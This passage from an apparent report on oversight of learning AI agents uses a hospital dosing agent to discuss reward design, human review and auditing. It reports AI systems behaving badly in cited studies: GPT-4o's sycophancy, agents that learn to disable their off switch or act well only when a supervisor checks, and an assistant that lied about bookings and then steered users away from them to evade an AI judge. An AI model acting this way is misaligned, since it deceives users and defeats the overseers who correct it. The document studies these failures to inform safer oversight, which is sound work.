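A better-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

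OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem, so the trial could hardly have exposed a fault in that signal. OpenAI published no figures and had changed several things at once, so its account cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

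People may also approve of an assistant that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. Those who heard the case for it rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and had greater trust in AI afterward. An agent rewarded for such ratings would have learned to argue for the conspiracy theory.

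### Evidence that gradual influence is weak

Real people may be much harder to change than simulated ones. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

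The large effect of open conversation fits other work. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because people have to agree to such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside studies, we should see signs of it by now, since every political campaign has access to the technology.

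The eight-week experiment is the best available evidence on slow influence, and it suggests that a recommender cannot easily remake a person's convictions. It does not rule out user tampering, because the chatbot followed a fixed instruction on one topic, whereas a learning agent would try many approaches and keep those that worked. An average shift of 1 point could also hide a large effect on a few people, as in the 2% result.

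Much of the harm from training on approval doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A sycophantic assistant agrees with what people already believe, unlike the covert chatbot, which argued against it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false report that a flight is booked is manipulation, and it takes effect immediately. The evidence that agents learn to please or mislead the people who rate them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they slowly change what people want.

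### What an agent learns from an override

When a clinician overrides the dosing agent, she protects the patient and adds to the data the agent learns from. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, pointed out that an agent that expects reward from a course of action may learn to avoid interruption, for example by disabling its off switch. They called an agent "safely interruptible" if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Q-learning already had this property, and they showed that a similar method, Sarsa, could easily be modified to have it.

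Q-learning estimates the value of what comes next by assuming that the agent takes its best action at the next step, even if a person stepped in. Sarsa instead uses the action that actually followed, including any override.

Suppose the dosing agent can propose a change of treatment before or after the consultant's ward round. If it proposes the change before the round, its preferred next dose is worth 10 points of future reward, but half the time the consultant replaces that dose with one worth 2. If it waits, its preferred dose is worth only 7, but nobody replaces it. An agent using Q-learning values the early proposal at 10, so it proposes before the round. An agent using Sarsa values the early proposal at 6, the average of 10 and 2, so it learns to wait until after the round. Nobody gave the agent a goal of avoiding the consultant. If her doses had earned more reward than its own, the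 Sarsa agent would have learned to propose changes before the round.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, by Langlois and Everitt (2021), compared four learning methods in small artificial environments. In one, an agent could choose a simulated task or a real one with a higher reward, and a flaw in both tasks let the agent gain an extra point by cheating. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first checked how it would behave in the simulation, and stopped it with a penalty if it would cheat there. In another environment, the agent could disable its off switch. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random.

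| Learning method | Under the supervisor | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tried to cheat on the real task and was stopped | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action the agent itself would choose | Tried to cheat on the real task and was stopped | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action actually taken | Chose the unsupervised simulation and cheated there | Yes | No |
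| Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep the highest-scoring | Behaved well in the simulation and cheated on the real task | Yes | No |

Agents trained with Q-learning repeatedly incurred the penalty, while those trained with evolution strategies earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that ignored oversight arguably preferable, because their open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

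The whisky result shows that an agent that ignores overrides also ignores other reasons why its future actions may differ from the ones it plans. In the hospital, it might recommend a high starting dose, assuming it will reduce the dose quickly, even if the clinicians on that unit always reduce doses slowly.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced the off-switch test, attributed the difference to whether a method is "on-policy", meaning it learns about the policy it is currently following, or "off-policy". Langlois and Everitt's results contradict this, because the version of Sarsa that ignored overrides is also on-policy. The difference depends on whether the method's calculations take account of the override. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also lists policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, among those that aren't safely interruptible unless engineers modify them. A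 hospital therefore can't assume that its agent will be indifferent to overrides.

Even Q-learning needs enough experience of each action. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that people must not interrupt the agent all the time during learning. If clinicians refuse every high dose for patients with poor circulation, the agent never observes how those patients respond and may keep recommending such doses.

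The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from the hospital's records. Suppose it proposes a dangerous dose, a clinician gives half of it, and the patient recovers. If the training data link the recovery to the proposed dose rather than the one given, the agent learns that the dangerous dose works. Such data overstate the quality of the agent's proposals, and the overstatement grows as clinicians get better at catching errors.

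### Why acceptance is a poor reward

Rewarding an agent for accepted recommendations can teach it to propose what clinicians readily accept, even when another treatment would save more patients. A hospital might choose this reward because overrides take up staff time and a clinician who refuses a dose often has information that the agent lacks. Suppose an unfamiliar dose gives a certain kind of patient a 90% chance of survival and a familiar dose gives 85%. Clinicians accept the familiar dose 98% of the time. They accept the unfamiliar one 60% of the time and otherwise give the familiar one. An agent rewarded for acceptance will propose the familiar dose, while one rewarded for survival will propose the unfamiliar dose, because 88% of patients survive even with the overrides (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85%).

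Acceptance also depends on things other than the quality of the dose. If clinicians accept more proposals at the end of a night shift, or tend to follow automated advice in general, the agent is rewarded for their inattention and can learn to make its proposals when they are less attentive. In a related problem with Meta's assistant, the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. A dosing agent rewarded for acceptance might similarly stop proposing that clinicians withhold a drug, even when they should.

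The safety committee would also lose a source of information. A falling override rate is already hard to interpret, and once the agent is rewarded when clinicians accept its recommendations, the rate may also fall because the agent has learned what they will agree to.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to shorten the agent's horizon, the length of time over which it counts rewards. In the two-content example, any discount factor below one third removes the incentive to change the user's taste. The myopic agent in Carroll and colleagues' simulation shifted tastes less than the long-term one. But a shorter horizon also stops the agent from planning for the user's benefit, so it might no longer play a song that leads to a better session later.

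An agent with a short horizon can still please or deceive people immediately. Williams and colleagues' assistants learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two steps. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback". A company can also select for long-term influence, even though no single version of the agent plans for it, if it retrains a myopic recommender every month and keeps the versions that retain the most users over a year.

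Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise for recommenders that serve several groups, such as viewers, creators and society at large. A separate model would represent each group, and every model except the viewers' could plan ahead. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works.

A second approach penalises changes in taste. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent on the sum of three scores: how well its choices suited users' current tastes, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The third score stands in for natural change. If the site in the two-content example adds only the score for starting tastes, with a weight of ν (nu), B becomes the better choice when

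γ > (1 + ν)/3

With equal weights (ν = 1), the threshold rises from one third to two thirds, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would still change the user's taste. To prevent this, ν would have to be at least 1.7.

In the simulation, the penalties raised the long-term agent's score on starting tastes from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, below the ordinary myopic agent's 5.71. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but few companies would consider a 30% fall in engagement slight. The method also needs a model of tastes, which nobody can observe directly, and it penalises welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection to rewarding an agent according to a fixed model of what the user likes. Someone who developed an interest in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their earlier tastes.

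A third approach bases the reward on the judgment of people who have the time and information to assess a recommendation properly. Meta's helpfulness score is a partial example, since it comes from trained annotators who compare answers. Annotators are harder to manipulate individually, because the assistant usually knows nothing about them, but they can still miss errors. They are also expensive, while users' reactions are free. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' priorities often differ from those of users, and suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that the assistant cannot make up for less helpful answers by earning more hearts.

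Using another AI model as the judge is cheaper but less reliable. Williams and colleagues had a model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but then learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge was less likely to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it did improve the assistant's scores on standard safety tests.

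A panel of clinicians could provide considered judgment on the dosing agent by reviewing a sample of cases each month. They would see each outcome but not the dose the agent proposed. Their time would be expensive, and their verdicts would arrive weeks after the decisions. The hospital would also have to act on those verdicts even when the agent is popular with its users. OpenAI's expert testers gave a warning of this kind before the GPT-4o launch, and the company has since committed to blocking releases on such evidence even when user trials look good.

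## How well people catch bad recommendations

A bedside check is usually one clinician reviewing one proposed dose, unlike a monthly panel review, and most oversight rules rely on checks of this kind. The check reduces errors only if the clinician stops more wrong doses than she introduces by overriding right ones.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, competence, time, the power to intervene and a reason to use it. To stop a high vasopressor dose recommended for a patient with poor circulation, the clinician has to know that the patient's fingers are cold and understand what the drug can do to them. She needs enough time at the bedside to connect the two. She also has to be able to enter a different dose on the screen and believe that her seniors won't hold the change against her. If any of these is missing, the high dose will probably go through.

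*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. It includes self-control, which even a knowledgeable and well-meaning reviewer can lose at the end of a night shift.

A reviewer who meets all these conditions could still do more harm than good. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A hospital that adopts this definition has to compare what happens to patients with and without the review, because training certificates and override counts can't show whether the review reduces harm.

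### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the dosing agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The clinician catches 60% of the wrong ones, which corrects 30 errors and leaves 20. She also overrides 4% of the 950 right ones, which gives 38 patients a wrong dose. The total is 58 errors, compared with 50 without any review.

The clinician makes few mistaken overrides as a percentage, but she has 19 times as many right recommendations to spoil as wrong ones to correct. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones she catches and f the share of right ones she overrides, review reduces the number of errors only when

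c × p > f × (1 − p)

When p is 5%, her catch rate must be more than 19 times her rate of mistaken overrides, but in the example it is only 15 times as high.

| Version of the example | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 58 |
| She catches 80% of wrong doses | 50 | 48 |
| She overrides 2% of right doses | 50 | 39 |
| The agent gets 100 doses wrong | 100 | 76 |
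| The agent gets 20 doses wrong | 20 | 47 |

If the other numbers stay the same, review starts to help when the reviewer catches more than 76% of wrong doses, when she overrides fewer than 3.2% of right ones, or when the agent is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. Improving the agent can therefore make her review harmful, even if she works as well as before.

Counting errors treats them as equally serious, which they seldom are. The clinician prevents 30 errors and adds 38, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she prevents are on average at least 27% more harmful than the ones she adds. That could easily be true if she mostly catches tenfold overdoses and her own mistakes are small adjustments. The example also assumes that every change she makes turns a wrong dose into a right one or a right dose into a wrong one, but in practice several doses may be acceptable.

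The hospital's log would show 68 overrides, combining the 30 good ones and the 38 bad ones. Another clinician might override 45 wrong doses and 23 right ones, leaving only 28 errors. The log would show 68 overrides for that clinician too, so the hospital couldn't tell from the log alone which of the two made fewer errors.

### Automation bias and harmful overrides

Automation bias makes people less likely to catch bad recommendations. It can cause errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a clinician misses a fall in blood pressure because the agent proposed no change. It can also cause errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a clinician gives the high dose the agent recommended even though the patient's fingers are cold.

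Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful", and Green found no policy that requires testing, before launch, how well people work with the algorithm. The sample was not representative, since ten of the documents concern controversial American tools for criminal justice and child welfare.

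Green then reviewed research on whether people can do what these policies expect, and concluded that they mostly can't. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. In other studies, automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

American judges often override algorithms, but Green argues that they typically do so for the worse. In several jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Whether each of those decisions was an error depends partly on how much risk a court should accept. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child-welfare staff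 overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers protect people from discrimination. In the experiment, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so changing the software did more to protect applicants than adding a reviewer.

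Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, attribute the reviewers' lapses mainly to a wish to serve their organisation's goals. Reviewers may also miss bad recommendations because they lack information. A recruiter can't tell from one rejected woman's file whether the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Someone has to compare many decisions to find that out.

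### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The broadest evidence on combined performance comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered more than 100 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved results when the people were better than the AI, but made them worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better. The
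 second result fits the dosing example, where a reviewer who is less accurate than the agent makes the results worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, however, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI therefore usually helps a person who would otherwise work unaided, but the average result is discouraging for adding a human reviewer to an accurate AI system.

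A particular hospital can't rely on the averages alone, because about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The experiments also tested people doing tasks with AI, not guarding against a rare disaster, and an average score can hide one fatal overdose among many small improvements.

The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also seems to contradict Green on explanations. It found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations, while Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more. Both findings can be true. If explanations lead people to follow a mostly accurate system more often, their average score will rise, but they will also miss more of its errors.

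### Intensive-care doctors in a simulator

The study closest to the dosing example is *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Imperial College London that included Matthieu Komorowski, who led the AI Clinician project. The researchers put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, then saw a recommendation and could revise the prescription. The recommendations resembled the AI Clinician's, but the researchers had written them. Four were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses.

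The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion also count, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92%. The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 29% doesn't include those requests, so 83% is the fairer comparison. The nurse, following a script, tried to talk doctors out of their decisions and succeeded only 5% of the time.

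These doctors were good at catching dangerous advice, but whether such reviewers reduce errors overall depends on how common dangerous advice is. In the experiment, 76 of 228 recommendations were unsafe. The doctors would have let through about 13 of them and stopped about 44 safe ones, making 57 errors in total, compared with 76 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations. If only 5% of recommendations were unsafe, the same rates would produce 284 errors per 1,000 with review and 50 without it. This calculation overstates the doctors' errors because it counts every stopped safe recommendation as an error. Nobody knows the ideal dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and a doctor who refuses one safe dose may well give another.

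Eye-tracking on half the doctors suggests how they caught the unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that these 19 doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. They didn't look appreciably more at the explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues report that the doctors also didn't return more often to the chart or the monitor. They probably recognised an extreme dose from what they already knew. A normal-looking dose that is wrong only for a patient with cold fingers would be harder to catch this way.

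The conditions also favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure and took more than five minutes per patient, while the clinician in the dosing example has about one. They also had good reason to stay alert, because a third of the advice was unsafe and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. The 83% is therefore closer to reviewers' best performance than to what a hospital should expect on an ordinary night.

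### Developers and the approval button

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about supervising AI agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Besides checking finished code, the developers set limits on what the agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, and watched while it ran. But they found its code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. Tests are a reasonable filter, but they can't catch errors that nobody thought to test for. Interviews also can't measure how many mistakes get through.

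Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do object when asked about the work as a whole.

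Anthropic also measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, which checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

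The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so having a person review commands after the classifier would have helped very little.

These figures have several weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with its classifier. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no code of their own to lose. The announcement also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands, and the 1,000-recommendation example shows how much that matters. Still, 13.6% is so far below the simulator's 83% that these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The doctors expected some bad advice and had minutes to consider a dose they had already worked out for themselves, whereas the testers faced one dangerous command in a long series of routine ones.

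Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That may be sensible if people make few such changes and know which changes are high-stakes.

### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Reviewers may also get worse at the job the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them to deal with the rare failures, which demand the most skill. Someone who approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it and loses track of the details. Beginners may never acquire the skill. And if the developer trains the agent on people's approvals, it may learn to produce work that tired reviewers approve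 without checking carefully.

The argument involves a loss of attention and a loss of skill, and the evidence for lost attention is stronger. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with fading attention, although the two figures come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command. A decline within one session is too quick to be a loss of skill, and a break might reverse it.

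As evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. The study concerns a relevant skill, but its observational design can't exclude other causes. They also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But these people weren't checking an agent's work, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. Much of the other evidence is professionals' own accounts of losing touch with their work. None of the evidence comes from tracking people who supervise agents over several months to see whether they catch fewer errors.

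Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent partway through a plan asks for permission to act. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they will fail to adapt. The loss of skill is plausible enough for a hospital to guard against, particularly among junior doctors who have never set doses without the agent, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in people who supervise agents.

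### What helps reviewers

The hospital could ask clinicians to enter their own dose before they see the agent's. This stops the agent's number from becoming the starting point for their judgment. Green, though sceptical of human oversight in general, cites experiments in which people used algorithmic advice better after making a preliminary decision of their own. The doctors in the Imperial simulator also wrote down a dose first, which may have contributed to their high catch rate.

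A recorded first judgment also lets the hospital measure the agent's influence. Festor and colleagues used this formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

If a clinician first enters 0.10, the agent advises 0.20 and she settles on 0.14, the influence of the advice is 0.4, on a scale from 0 (she ignored it) to 1 (she adopted it). In the simulator, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so some doctors who refused a dangerous dose may still have moved towards it. If a clinician has to calculate every dose before seeing the advice, the agent saves her little time. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

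By planting errors, a hospital can estimate how many real ones a reviewer is likely to catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, inserting images of threats into X-ray scans. If the hospital planted 50 wrong doses and a clinician caught 30, it could estimate her catch rate at 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The software would have to stop any planted dose she accepted from reaching a patient. The hospital would also have to keep the planted doses out of the agent's training records, or the agent would learn from proposals it never made. And it would have to check her overrides separately, because a clinician who refused everything would catch every planted error.

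Reviewers can also do better by checking fewer cases. Faas and colleagues asked four groups to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers, and gave them 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as focusing on borderline cases.

In the dosing example, suppose a screening rule picks out 200 of the 1,000 recommendations, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. With the same accuracy as before, the clinician corrects 24 errors and adds about six, so about 32 remain instead of 58. She also has five times as long to review each case. But if the rule were no better than chance, the 200 cases would contain only about 10 errors, and about 52 would remain. The hospital could select patients whose conditions were rare in the training records instead of relying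 on the agent's own confidence. It could also add a random sample to find out what the rule misses.

Rotation addresses both fatigue and loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, and between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. A clinician who sets doses without the agent one week in four stays in practice, and the hospital can compare its results with and without the agent. But patients treated that week go without the agent's advice, which is a loss if the advice is good.

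Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This suggests another arrangement, in which the agent calculates the dose while the clinician examines the patient for things the agent can't measure. But the finding is only a correlation, and the researchers call for controlled experiments.

### Moving the burden to institutions

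Green doubts that training and better design can fully solve the problem. Organisations adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Green also thinks that a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable and draw blame away from the leaders who chose it. Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a government agency to justify an algorithm before using it.

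In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether to use the algorithm in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm has proved and how much human discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make most of the decisions that need little discretion, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In the cases between, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

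An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would also have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. In the proposal's second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and could refuse approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

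For a public hospital, this would mean having its own clinicians use the dosing agent in a simulator and publishing the results. The hospital would have to show that clinicians do better with the agent than without it and that they catch its errors, rather than assume that a clinician's sign-off protects the patient.

The proposal's main drawback is delay. Green's default for the cases in between is to have people decide alone, but the 2026 meta-analysis found that people with AI usually outperform people without it. If the dosing agent would save lives, patients it could have saved would die while the hospital gathered evidence. A limited, closely monitored trial could reduce that harm, but it would put the agent into use before the public had approved the full case for it.

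Early tests on members of the public may also mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so an agency that relied on crowdworkers for testing might reject a tool that would help professionals. Public approval is a separate problem, because a city council may be able to judge whether police should use facial recognition but has little basis for judging a vasopressor policy. Green's plan is also designed for governments, and a landlord's pricing software or a private user's AI assistant has no obvious elected body to approve it.

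Institutions would still need people at the bedside. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight: someone who can stop an individual output, someone who looks for patterns over weeks and can retrain the system, and someone who enforces legal and contractual duties. This is compatible with Green's proposal and probably the better design for a hospital, because only someone on the ward can stop a dose that is about to be given, even if a committee can discover that the agent overdoses patients with poor circulation.

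Green would also require agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm after its launch. With monthly retraining, the hospital would have to repeat its tests of clinicians, because they might not catch a new version's mistakes.

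## Auditing a system that keeps changing

The hospital needs an audit to find out whether the agent overdoses a whole group of patients. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, by its operator or by outsiders. A reviewer checks whether one patient should get a particular dose, whereas an auditor might check whether patients with poor circulation received higher doses over the past six months than the hospital's protocol allows, and whether anybody tested the agent after its last retraining. The findings usually come too late to help the patients in the sample.

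A single inspection of a learning agent also goes out of date. If the hospital commissions an audit every March and retrains the agent every month, the auditors examine one of the twelve policies it uses in a year. Facebook updates its notification agent daily, so a yearly audit would cover one policy in 365. Successive policies may be almost identical, in which case the old results still hold, but someone has to compare the policies to find out.

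The hospital can therefore audit the process that produces the policies: the reward, the records used for retraining, the tests a new version must pass, and the person who can block its release. It can also repeat simple tests automatically. For example, it could run every new version on the same 1,000 past cases and send any large change in the proposed dose to a pharmacist. That would catch a rise in doses for patients with poor circulation if the cases included enough of these patients.

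### Reward Reports

An auditor needs to know what the developer meant the agent to do. Developers often describe a trained model in a model card, a short document about its intended uses and test results. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that even a series of model cards is not enough for a system that changes through use. The cards leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would prove them wrong. A Reward Report covers these points in six sections.

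| Section | What it records | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when the reward is in force | The hospital, since March |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the planning horizon, the measures in the reward and those watched outside it | The reward counts survival and blood pressure; staff also watch for injuries to fingers and toes |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests are at stake, and how people can contest an action | A family can ask for a review |
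| Implementation | The reward formula, inputs, permitted actions, learning method and retraining data | Clinicians' overrides enter the monthly retraining |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far they apply to real use | Results from a simulator |
| System maintenance | Dates for revision, events that force an early one, and a log of changes | Any amputation triggers a revision |

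One of the worked examples covers MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. MovieLens predicts ratings and doesn't plan ahead, so it is not a reinforcement-learning agent in the strict sense. But the researchers retrain it on ratings that its own pages helped to generate. It puts films in order by this score:

score = 0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(popularity)

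Popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days, and "rank" converts each quantity to a scale from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. A film ranked 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.2 for popularity scores 0.875, so it appears below a film ranked 0.90 on both, which scores 0.90. The user would probably like the first film more.

The MovieLens report also documents how a technical change affected users. In 2003 a new recommendation method required newcomers to rate 15 films before getting any recommendations. This took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% never finished. The researchers dropped the requirement in 2014.

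Gilbert and colleagues wrote the MovieLens report long afterwards from the site's published history, so it doesn't show whether a busy team would keep such a document up to date. Popularity became part of the score in version 4.0, in 2014, but the report's change log entry for that version leaves this out, and a reader has to find it in another section. They record no instances of reward hacking at MovieLens, but they also note that the site's data are too coarse to detect the effects of its recommendations, which makes the lack of recorded instances less reassuring.

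A second example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Gilbert and colleagues wrote their report on it with help from Meta's team, but they still could not state how often Meta would retrain the chatbot or what event would prompt a review. An auditor could use these gaps to decide what to ask next.

The most detailed log of changes is fictional and covers an agent that advises self-driving cars near a motorway exit in California. In April, officials notice that the agent is slowing diesel vehicles and begin to measure the effect. In May, they note a large fall in diesel traffic at the exit and change nothing. In June, residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and the officials use the log to trace the cause. The log speeds up the diagnosis, but even in this invented case more than two months pass between the first sign and a response.

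In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for regulators, standards bodies and civil-society groups, and wanted third parties to be able to audit the design choices the reports record. No company appears to keep one for a live system, and the project's home page, Reward Reports, names no adopters. Lambert notes in *Deep RL Course documentation* that the companies concerned are largely unregulated, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public", but the public can document only what companies disclose.

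*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes a similar record for medicine. It would list every component of the reward, every constraint on the agent's actions and the highest level of evidence the system has reached. The levels are, in order, analysis of old records, validation on outside data, silent deployment (in which the agent makes proposals that don't affect care), assisted use, randomised evaluation and monitored operation. Monthly retraining complicates this ranking because each new version needs its own evidence. The hospital could run each new version silently for a week before release, which would show whether its proposals had changed but not how the changes would affect patients.

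### What logs can show about another policy

A Reward Report describes a system's design, while a log records what the system did. For each proposal by the dosing agent, the log should contain the patient's measurements as the agent received them, the doses it could have proposed, the dose it proposed, its probability of choosing that dose, and the policy version. It should also contain the clinician's response, the dose the patient got, and the outcome. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't specifically require them to record the probability of choosing the proposed dose.

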